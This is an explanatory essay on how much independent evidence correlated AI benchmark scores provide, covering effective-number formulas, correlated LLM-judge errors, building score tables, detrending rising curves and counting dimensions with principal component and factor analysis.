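# How much independent evidence many rising AI benchmark curves provide

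## What it means for benchmark curves to be independent evidence

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, outside testers and governments use benchmarks to compare AI models, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. New models tend to beat old ones on many benchmarks at once, so announcements and forecasts often rely on how many scores have risen. That number is stronger evidence the more independent the scores are. Scores are independent evidence when an error in one gives no reason to expect the same error in the others.

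Google DeepMind's table of results for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, for example, compares four models on twenty benchmarks, from graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics to reading scanned documents and running a simulated vending business. Gemini 3 Pro came first on nineteen of them. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where it scored 76.2% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%.

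Such a table could be counted as nineteen separate facts, or as the single fact that Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest general model of its month, which any reasonable test would have shown. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from a research institute that collects benchmark results, starts from the same table and points out that models improve on most of the benchmarks together, even though the benchmarks supposedly measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, the model ranked first of 147 on the institute's single capability scale at its release and has since fallen to 59th of 248.

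The number of rows in a table can overstate the number of separate benchmarks, even before any statistical analysis. Google DeepMind's table for the newer Gemini 4 Neon has nineteen rows, and the model leads on sixteen. But two of the rows are composite indices, which average other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company that produces one of these indices, lists its components. Five of them, which together make up 55% of the index's weight, also have their own rows in Google DeepMind's table, in the same version or a closely related one. Two more rows come from a single coding benchmark, SWE-sweep, run under two different harnesses (a harness is the software that gives the model a task and carries out the model's actions).

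### Curves, correlation and latent factors

A benchmark curve plots models' scores against their release dates. Two benchmarks correlate when models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no linear relation, and negative when a high score on one goes with a low score on the other. If many benchmarks correlate, a statistician can describe much of the pattern with a latent factor, an unobserved quantity inferred from scores that rise and fall together.

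AI benchmarks correlate strongly with one another. Epoch AI compared fifteen of them in pairs, using the rankings of models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. Some of this correlation reflects release dates. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Still, a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models, also showed one dominant factor.

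### Three claims that rising curves might support

Whether this correlation is good or bad news depends on the claim.

The most modest claim is that models are improving overall. Agreement between benchmarks supports this claim even if they all measure the same thing, because noisy measurements of a single quantity should agree, and averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. Luck alone then moves the score by about 7 percentage points either way (one standard deviation). Averaging the scores from twenty such benchmarks reduces this to 1.6 points.

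If twenty benchmarks all measure the same quantity, even a precise average of their scores does not show that models are improving in twenty separate abilities. Researchers who look for separate directions in benchmark scores find few of them. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports about 1.7 for a leaderboard of six benchmarks, and *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports about 7 for a set of 31.

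A low count does not refute the claim of many separate abilities either. Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce it. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so a high correlation leaves the claim unproven. Supporting it requires another kind of evidence, such as what happens to a skill that no developer has trained for.

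The most important claims for policy are narrower ones, that a particular trend will continue or that models have a particular ability. If every curve has risen because developers kept buying more computing power and training data, then twenty rising curves mostly reflect that spending, and cutting it would slow the rise of all of them in the same year. Epoch AI expects general improvement to continue in the contingent world only as long as growth and investment pay for it.

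A particular ability can be missing while the general level is high. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the model that led on nineteen benchmarks solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests, and none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The company concluded that it had reached none of its critical capability levels, the thresholds for dangerous ability in its safety policy. It also scored 1% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, as Epoch AI records. Google DeepMind's previous top model had scored 1% as well. (The best score is now 41%.)

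All of these claims are weaker when benchmarks share errors. The two SWE-sweep rows suggest how large such errors can be. With the providers' own harnesses, Gemini 4 Neon scores 39.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 8.3%. With the Mini-SWE harness, they score 12.8% and 11.6%, so the lead shrinks from about 31 points to about one. If the same favourable harness helps a model on every coding benchmark in the table, it raises all those scores together, and averaging them will not remove the advantage. This is a problem when the question is what the model itself can do, though a company might reasonably count a good harness as part of the product. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can have the same effect.

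### What twenty correlated measures are worth

A calculation shows how fast shared error reduces the benefit of adding benchmarks. Suppose k benchmarks all measure the same quantity. Each benchmark's error has variance s² (the average squared deviation from the mean), and the errors of any two benchmarks have correlation r, so their covariance is rs².

The variance of the sum of the k errors is the sum of all their variances and covariances. There are k variances, each equal to s², and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². The total is ks² + k(k − 1)rs². The mean is the sum divided by k, so its variance is this total divided by k²:

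**variance of the mean = s²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k**

With r = 0 this is the familiar s²/k. Now ask how many uncorrelated measures would have given an equally precise mean. A mean of n uncorrelated measures has variance s²/n, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number:

**n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]**

Twenty benchmarks have an effective number of 20 when r = 0, 3.0 (20/6.7) when r = 0.3, and 1.4 (20/14.3) when r = 0.7. At the two higher values of r, adding more benchmarks hardly raises the effective number. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k gives 1/[r + (1 − r)/k]. As k grows, (1 − r)/k approaches zero, so the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

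| Correlation r | 5 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks | 100 benchmarks | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The same problem arises outside AI. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with dependent errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains why for panels of evaluators: averaging reduces the part of the error that varies from one evaluator to the next but leaves the part they share unchanged.

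The formula gives the exact variance of a simple average even if the pairs have different correlations, provided that the errors have equal variances and r is the mean correlation over all pairs. The ceiling can change, however, because adding benchmarks from a new source can lower the mean correlation. When errors are clustered, for example by developer or subject, analysts often prefer robust variance estimation, which doesn't need a single value of r.

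Nobody can observe a benchmark's error directly, because nobody knows a model's true ability. But r can be measured in a related problem, the use of language models as judges, when the right answers are known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.2, independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%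 of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower error correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten judges built from five small open models, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more correlated among stronger judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, a test that counted every vote as independent found one system significantly better than another, while a test that allowed for the shared errors did not. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number of judges describes the precision of an average and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

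These values are for judges, so they do not carry over to benchmarks. But they make it plausible that using a different company's product does not guarantee a different error.

### Which correlation belongs in the formula

The most common mistake with this formula is to use the correlation between measurements instead of the correlation between their errors. Suppose ten judges each answer yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, their errors are independent, and the correct answer is yes half the time. Any two judges' votes will have a correlation of 0.81, because both judges are mostly right about the same facts. Putting 0.81 into the formula would make the ten judges equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. The correct figure for the precision of their average is ten, because the correlation between their errors is zero.

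The same mistake is easy to make with benchmarks, because the correlation anyone can compute from published scores is the between-model correlation, which measures how far two benchmarks agree about which models are good. If r is Epoch AI's median of 0.73, fifteen benchmarks are worth 1.3 independent ones. But much of that 0.73 may come from the overall ability the benchmarks are meant to measure, so the 1.3 figure doesn't show that fifteen benchmarks measure that ability hardly better than one does.

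For the claim that models are improving overall, r has to be the correlation between errors, which a score table does not show. To see why, we can split each score into three parts: general ability, an error common to all of the model's scores, and a remainder specific to that benchmark (special skills, luck). We assume that the three parts vary independently and that their variances across models add up to 1.

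| | General ability | Shared error | Remainder | Between-model correlation | Error correlation | Worth of 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scores | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 20 |
| Inflated scores | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The between-model correlation is 0.7 in both rows because it includes everything the benchmarks share, both ability and error. The error correlation is the shared error as a fraction of everything that is not general ability, which is 0.1/0.4 in the lower row. Both cases would produce score tables with the same pattern of correlations, but twenty benchmarks are equivalent to 20 independent measures of general ability in the upper row and 3.5 in the lower. An analyst therefore has to estimate the shared error from other data, for instance by running the models on new questions or under one common harness.

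The between-model correlation is the right one for judging the claim of many separate abilities. With r = 0.7, the models' averages over twenty benchmarks vary as much as their averages over 1.4 unrelated benchmarks would. This figure is a crude measure of how much the benchmarks repeat one another. It is not a count of abilities, and some of the repetition may come from errors the benchmarks share.

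Evaluating a forecast that the curves will keep rising requires another correlation, the one between the curves' departures from their own trend lines. If those departures correlate at 0.7, a year in which all twenty curves stay on trend counts as about 1.4 independent confirmations. Even 1.4 is optimistic, because past departures don't reflect shocks that haven't happened yet.

A high between-model correlation helps when the question is whether a model has one particular ability, because known scores can then predict an unknown one. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, including pairs with the untested one, then the average of k known scores explains kr²/[1 + (k − 1)r] of the variance between models on the new test. With r = 0.7, that is 49% for one known benchmark and 69% for twenty, and it can never exceed 70%. With twenty benchmarks, the typical prediction error is still 56% of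 what it would be with none. The calculation also assumes that the untested ability correlates with the benchmarks as strongly as they correlate with one another, which is hard to know for something like the newer cybersecurity challenges until somebody runs them.

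## Building the table of scores without creating false correlations

Measuring correlations between benchmarks requires a score table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Whoever builds the table decides which models and benchmarks to include, how to handle missing scores, and what scale to use. Each choice can change the correlations, and in one case below, the choice of models reverses a correlation's sign.

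### Which models get a row

A leaderboard may list one model several times, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Open models also have many fine-tunes, which are copies trained a little further. These near-duplicate rows make a table look bigger than it is. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 across 20 models. The usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.77. If the analyst enters every model five times, the correlation stays at 0.5, but the sample size in the formula rises to 100 and the interval shrinks to 0.34–0.63, even though the table contains no new data.

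Including more variants of some model families than others also changes the correlation itself, because a family with thirty variants counts thirty times. Sha and Zhao used more than 8,400 model evaluations from only about 700 model families, an average of roughly twelve per family.

One remedy is to keep a single row per model, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) do in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, usually choosing the setting the model's developer features. They point out that otherwise one variant's scores would predict another's almost perfectly, and the table would look simpler because of repeated measurement rather than shared ability.

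Merging rows can have a large effect, though. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in which each row is one model at one reasoning setting. Among the 96 rows with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Keeping only the best setting of each model left 89 rows and raised the figure to 90.2%. Zhu treats 74.5% as the cautious estimate. But removing seven rows changed the figure by about 16 percentage points, so it is not very stable, and it makes sense to report both versions.

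### Which benchmarks get a column

Developers choose which scores to publish, and they have little reason to publish the bad ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from release posts, technical reports and public leaderboards. About half came from the models' own developers according to one passage of the paper, and about four in five according to another. Outside evaluators also choose what to test, and they tend to add tests of whatever is topical. A table with ten coding benchmarks and one medical benchmark will mostly show how coding benchmarks correlate with each other.

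Columns can be near-duplicates too. Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups of models they tried. Composite indices are a worse problem because they are calculated from other columns. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between its single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the benchmarks that go into it, and notes that this is expected.

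Two columns can also correlate because they share a grader. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, warns that several of them use the same language model as a judge, so their correlations may partly reflect that judge's biases. The study uses a regression to separate the effect of a shared concept from that of a shared format on the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Format here means whether a language model grades the benchmark. To run such a check, the analyst has to record the judge, the harness and the tester for every column.

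Fixing the selection rule before looking at any scores is the best protection against choosing benchmarks that give a pleasing answer. Zhu kept benchmarks with scores for at least sixty models. Thirteen passed, and Zhu kept models with scores on at least eight of them. Zhu confirmed both limits using only counts of filled cells in the table.

### What to do with empty cells

Most cells in a large public table of scores are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and had scores for 7.6% of the combinations. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped sparse rows and columns, they had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the combinations.

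Which scores are missing depends on a model's age and how much attention it gets. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Evaluators had stopped running the early benchmarks by the time the late models appeared, and the late benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), laboratories and leaderboard operators test frontier models on more benchmarks than other models, so an index built from public scores is least precise for the models that few people tested.

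The simplest treatment is to keep only the models with a score in every column. This avoids estimating missing scores, but it removed 325 of Zhu's 421 rows, and the conclusions then apply only to the frontier configurations on which someone had run the newest tests.

Another option is to compute each correlation from all the models that have scores on both benchmarks. This uses more data, but each correlation then describes a different group of models, and the correlations can be inconsistent with one another. For example, if benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.9, and B and C also correlate at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more in any single group of models, but a table built pair by pair can easily show 0.3. Methods that extract factors from such a table may fail or return impossible values, such as negative variances.

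Filling each gap with the column's average usually distorts the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and half the scores in each column are missing at random. If the same models are missing from both, filling in averages leaves the correlation at 0.8. If the gaps in one column are unrelated to the gaps in the other, the correlation drops to 0.4. The filled table will therefore tend to group benchmarks by which models people ran on them, and so often by release date. Sha and Zhao also fill gaps with averages, but fewer than 5% of their cells were missing, so the distortion should be small. With three-quarters of the cells missing, it would be severe. It would be even worse if only frontier models had scores on a hard benchmark, since every weak model would then be given the frontier models' average.

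More elaborate methods predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a two-factor model whose predictions are typically off by 4.6 percentage points, which is accurate enough for deciding whether a test is worth running. But a table completed this way can't be used to count the factors, because most of its cells come from a model that assumes there are two. They therefore checked their general factor against the reported scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it.

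### Scores near 0 and 100%

Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, which make the relationship between benchmarks nonlinear. Suppose four models take an easy test and a hard one, and a single ability determines their scores on both.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Hard test | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |

The models rank identically on both tests, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only 0.59. The easy test separates the weak models and the hard test separates the strong ones. The usual repair is the logit, which replaces a percentage s with

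**logit(s) = ln[s / (100 − s)]**

The logit transform stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% becomes 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 95% becomes 0.75. This is reasonable if halving the error rate from 10% to 5% is a bigger achievement than the five-point gain suggests. On the logit scale, the four models' scores correlate almost perfectly.

The choice of how to transform scores mattered in Zhu's data, where scores on some benchmarks were bunched near zero. Taking logits raised the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%, and using ranks raised it to 94.5%. The choice of stretching function matters less for predicting missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried seven treatments of the scores. With their preferred method, the logit, the similar probit and a version based on ranks all gave typical errors between 4.6 and 4.7 points.

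The logit is infinite at 0 and 100%, so the analyst has to move those scores inwards first, by an arbitrary amount. Changing a perfect score to 99.5% gives a logit of 5.3, and changing it to 99.9% gives 6.9. Near the ends, luck on a few questions also makes a large difference to the logit. The plain formula puts the floor at 0%, but random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%. Ratings with no fixed maximum, such as Elo scores from head-to-head comparisons, don't need the logit.

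### Epoch AI's correlations and the effective number

Epoch AI's analysis, which found the median correlation of 0.73, uses rank correlations because benchmarks saturate and their relations are unlikely to be linear. It computes the correlation between two benchmarks from the models scored on both, and includes only a set of benchmarks in which every pair has at least five such models. The number of benchmarks is given as 17 in the summary but 15 in the description of the method.

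That median gives an effective number of 1.3 for either 15 or 17 benchmarks. This number is rough even as a measure of overlap. The formula uses the mean correlation, but Epoch AI reports the median. The formula also assumes that all the correlations describe the same models. And with only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

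The range of release dates, which Epoch AI warns about, is probably a bigger problem because it differs between benchmarks. Results for METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores have much more room to disagree with those of other benchmarks. Some of the difference between high and low correlations in the table may therefore come from these different date ranges.

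### Why rising curves correlate anyway

Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other. The correlation calculation subtracts each column's average from its scores, then multiplies each model's two results together. Early models are below average in both columns and late models are above average in both, so nearly all the products are positive.

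Yule (1926) described and named this problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*. Johansen (2007) recounts in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* that Yule's simulations suggested that, for some kinds of wandering series, the correlation does not converge to zero however much data one collects.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how badly this misleads a standard significance test. They generated pairs of unrelated 50-value random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A test that should find a false relationship 5% of the time found one in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they used five unrelated series to explain a sixth, the rate was 96%. In a real example they cite, the money stock and other spending explained 99% of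 the variation in British consumption between 1947 and 1962, but when the same regression used yearly changes, it explained none of the variation.

AI scores rise strongly with release date on some benchmarks, but not on all. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a different rank correlation, Kendall's, to compare release date with each model's success rate on individual benchmarks at the largest computing budget tested. The correlation is 0.94 for cybersecurity challenges and 0.87 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 0.07 for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The trend alone would therefore make the cybersecurity and mathematics scores correlate, but it would add very little correlation to a pair that includes HealthBench.

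A short formula shows how much correlation the trend supplies. Suppose both benchmarks rise, a straight line through time explains a fraction a of the variance in one and b in the other, and the departures from the two lines have correlation d. Then

**r = √(ab) + d√[(1 − a)(1 − b)]**

In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. With those values, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be 0.58 even if d were zero.

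### A correlation that disappears

In this invented example, one new model comes out each quarter and is scored on two tests. The trend line rises by 6 points a quarter on test A and by 5 on test B, and every score is 4 points above or below its trend line.

| Quarter | Test A | Test B | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 14 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 28 | 16 | −4 | −4 |
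| 4 | 42 | 29 | +4 | +4 |
| 5 | 48 | 26 | +4 | −4 |
| 6 | 46 | 39 | −4 | +4 |
| 7 | 52 | 44 | −4 | +4 |
| 8 | 66 | 41 | +4 | −4 |

The raw scores correlate at 0.91. The departures from trend agree in four quarters and disagree in four, and their correlation is exactly zero, as is the correlation between the quarterly changes in A and B. If the departures had agreed in all eight quarters, the raw correlation would have been 0.999. Going from no relation beyond the trend to a perfect one would therefore raise the raw correlation only from 0.91 to 0.999, so a high raw correlation between two rising curves is weak evidence of such a relation.

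There are three common remedies, and each has a drawback. The example uses two of them, removing a fitted trend and correlating changes instead of levels. The third is to compare only models released close together.

Krakauer split the models into periods and computed the mean correlation among four benchmarks. It was 0.90 for eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 0.73 for seven from the middle of 2024, and 0.43 for four later ones. Four models are too few to establish that the correlation fell. Using short periods also lowers correlations, because models of the same age differ less. If the variance in ability is four times the variance of the noise in each test, two tests of that ability correlate at 0.8. If a shorter period reduces the variance in ability to that of the noise, they correlate at 0.5.

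Changes are noisier than levels because each change contains the errors of two scores. On the 50-question benchmark from the previous section, luck moved a score by about 7 points, so it moves the difference between two models' scores by about 10. If a new model is really only 5 points better than its predecessor, this noise will hide most of the relation between changes on different benchmarks. Granger and Newbold recommend analysing both levels and changes, then interpreting the results together.

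Removing the trend keeps all the models, and in real data much of the correlation remains. With 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found a mean correlation of 0.71 after subtracting a straight line from each benchmark. The largest component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The 90% share implies a mean correlation of about 0.87 before the subtraction. The five benchmarks were worth 1.1 unrelated ones before the subtraction and 1.3 after it. Zhu's result is less certain. Adjusting for date lowered the largest factor's share by 14.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one row per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

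### What detrending can wrongly remove

Newer models have better data, better algorithms and more training, so adjusting scores for release date removes some real progress, as Zhu points out. If one general ability drives scores on all the benchmarks and rises steadily, detrending subtracts most of it and leaves the differences between models of the same age. A low correlation among those differences would not show that the benchmarks measure separate abilities, because it could also mean that models released together are much alike.

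Whether to detrend the scores therefore depends on the claim being tested. The trend is the evidence that models are improving overall, so removing it would be a mistake when testing that claim. Detrended correlations are a better guide to whether twenty benchmarks have measured twenty separate abilities, because raw correlations also reflect the fact that all the scores rose. A buyer choosing between models on sale this month also needs the detrended correlations.

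Detrending can also remove too little. Zhu and Krakauer both subtract straight lines. If progress on two benchmarks speeds up, both curves will lie above their lines at the start and end and below them in the middle, so the departures from those lines will correlate even if the curves have only their shape in common. Model size has a similar effect, because developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and the small ones fall below trend on nearly every benchmark.

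### When the choice of models reverses the sign

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, includes MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories. Across all 4,576 models in Sha and Zhao's copy of the leaderboard, scores on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of about +0.50. Among the 188 of those models with published scores for every subtask, the correlation is −0.64, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54. All fifteen pairs of benchmarks have positive correlations in the full group, but six have clearly negative correlations in the smaller one.

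In their introduction, Sha and Zhao call this a Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a relation, and attribute it to model size. Large models do better on both tests, so mixing sizes could produce a positive correlation even if the two scores were negatively correlated among models of the same size. If they are right, the two groups should agree once the analyst controls for size.

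Model size seems to explain part of the positive correlation in the full group and almost none of the negative one in the smaller group. Controlling for the number of parameters changes the correlation in the smaller group only from −0.635 to −0.625. Splitting that group by size also leaves the correlation negative, at −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. In the full group, controlling for size lowers the correlation to +0.32, based on the 3,502 models of known size. Sha and Zhao also report a positive correlation in each of the seven subgroups of the full leaderboard they examined, some of which were size bands.

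The remaining explanations are selection and differences in training style, which the later part of the paper also suggests. The 188 models over-represent well-known names, and that kind of selection can create a negative correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose equal numbers of models are good at both tests, good only at MATH, good only at MuSR, and good at neither, so the two skills are uncorrelated. If nobody publishes detailed scores for the models that are good at neither, the skills correlate at −0.5 among the rest. Nobody has shown that this happened here. Testing it would require subtask scores for a random sample of the other 4,388 models.

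The larger group contains many variants of the same few models, so it isn't necessarily the right one to use. Someone choosing among well-known open models may care more about the group of 188. Neither group includes the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose scores appear in most announcements, so the correlation among those models could have either sign.

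## Counting how many dimensions the scores contain

Twenty benchmarks might measure twenty separate abilities, one ability twenty times, or something in between. Researchers usually count the dimensions with principal component analysis or factor analysis. Both methods start from the correlations between benchmarks, so any distortion in the correlations carries over into the count. Researchers also use different rules to decide which dimensions are real, and these rules can give very different counts for the same scores.

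### Principal component analysis

The analyst first standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives every benchmark a variance of 1. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as benchmarks. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the component's share of the total variance.

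Suppose four benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7. By symmetry, the first component gives each a weight of ½, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of the entries in the correlation matrix, or (4 + 12 × 0.7)/4 = 3.1. The other three components are contrasts, such as the difference between two benchmarks, and each has variance 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These variances are the eigenvalues, and the first component accounts for 3.1/4, or 77.5%, of the total variance.

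The participation ratio turns this list into a single number:

**participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)**

Sha and Zhao call this ratio the effective dimensionality. It would be 4 if the four eigenvalues were equal, and 1 if one component held all the variance. Here it is 16/9.88, or 1.62.

The effective number for the same four benchmarks is 4/[1 + 3 × 0.7], or 1.29. It is lower because it describes the precision of a simple average, which depends only on how much the benchmarks vary together. The participation ratio also gives some credit for the variance in the three contrasts. When all the correlations are equal, it simplifies to

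**k / [1 + (k − 1)r²]**

This is the effective-number formula with r² in place of r, so it gives a larger number whenever the correlation is between 0 and 1. Twenty benchmarks that correlate at 0.3 have an effective number of 3.0 but a participation ratio of 7.4. Using a published effective dimensionality as the number of independent measurements can therefore make the error bar on an average too small.

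### Factor analysis

Principal component analysis only redescribes the scores, including whatever luck is in them. Factor analysis assumes a model of how the scores arise. With a single factor, the model is

**score on benchmark i = loading i × factor + error i**

Each benchmark has its own error term, and the errors of different benchmarks don't correlate. For standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings, so the analyst looks for loadings whose products match the observed correlations. In the example, every loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, so the factor accounts for 70% of each benchmark's variance and the error for the other 30%.

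The same table therefore gives three different percentages. The factor explains 70% of the total variance and 100% of the variance that the benchmarks share. The first principal component explains 77.5% of the total variance, more than the factor does, because an average of four scores still contains some of each score's error. A paper's percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it is. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested models on eight Danish tasks and reported that one principal component explains 75% of the variance. Its abstract gives 95% for one factor, probably because that figure counts only shared variance.

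"Error" here includes any real skill that only one benchmark tests, as well as luck. Errors that all the benchmarks share are counted as part of the factor.

With two or more factors, the correlations no longer determine what the factors are. Correlated mathematics and coding factors can fit exactly as well as a general factor and a second factor that contrasts mathematics with coding. Analysts choose between these descriptions by rotating the factors, often so that each benchmark loads heavily on as few as possible. Rotation makes the factors easier to name, but it can divide a general factor among several named skills.

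The choice between principal component analysis and factor analysis matters most after the first dimension. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied both to a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. Beyond the first dimension, the agreement between components and factors fell as low as 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. They prefer factor analysis, partly because across 13 models the average of their eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, against 0.28 for the principal components. But the plain average of the task scores had a correlation of about 0.86, so this comparison is a poor argument for either method.

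### Deciding how many factors are real

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component varies more than a single benchmark does. With few models, the rule keeps far too many components, because chance alone produces some large eigenvalues. With 60 models and 44 unrelated benchmarks, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would be above 1.

Parallel analysis checks whether each component's eigenvalue is larger than chance would be likely to produce. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape, or shuffles each column of the real table separately, and computes the eigenvalues each time. The first real component counts if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The analyst then compares the second eigenvalues in the same way, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails.

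With few models, parallel analysis misses factors that exist. For example, the first eigenvalue for two benchmarks is 1 plus the size of their correlation, so it is 1.5 if they correlate at 0.5. That is above the threshold from random data for 100 models, which is about 1.2, but below the threshold of 1.63 for ten models, so parallel analysis would miss the factor with only ten models.

Parallel analysis has another weakness that adding more models does not fix. A very strong first factor leaves little variance for the others, but the usual version of the test still compares them with random tables that have no strong factor. The following table compares the four benchmarks from the earlier example with four others, two on coding and two on mathematics.

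| | One factor | Two related factors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations | 0.7 for every pair | 0.85 within a subject, 0.6 between subjects |
| Eigenvalues | 3.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3.05, 0.65, 0.15, 0.15 |
| First component's share | 77.5% | 76% |
| Participation ratio | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Effective number | 1.29 | 1.31 |

The two cases have almost identical summary figures, although coding and mathematics are separate abilities only in the second. Parallel analysis would find one factor in both cases, because a second eigenvalue of 0.65 is below the value of about 1 that unrelated benchmarks produce. Some newer versions of the test avoid this by comparing the second eigenvalue with that of random tables that already contain the first factor.

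A split-half check tests whether a component reappears in different models. The analyst randomly divides the models into two halves, runs the analysis on each, and correlates the two sets of weights. With few models, each half is so small that a real component may fail to reappear. Components with nearly equal eigenvalues are also unstable at any realistic number of models. In the one-factor example, the three contrasts all have eigenvalue 0.3, so which contrasts appear in each half depends on chance. Near-duplicate models cause the opposite error. If a family's fine-tunes are split evenly between the halves, a quirk of that family will appear in both and look like a reproducible ability. Keeping each family in a single half prevents this.

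Confirmatory factor analysis can distinguish the two cases in the table. The analyst states in advance which benchmarks load on which factors, estimates the loadings, and compares the correlations they imply with the observed ones. If a single factor drives all four benchmarks, the correlation between the two coding benchmarks times the correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks must equal the product of two correlations that each pair a different coding benchmark with a different mathematics benchmark. Both products are 0.49 in the one-factor case, but they are 0.72 and 0.36 in the other, which a single factor can't produce.

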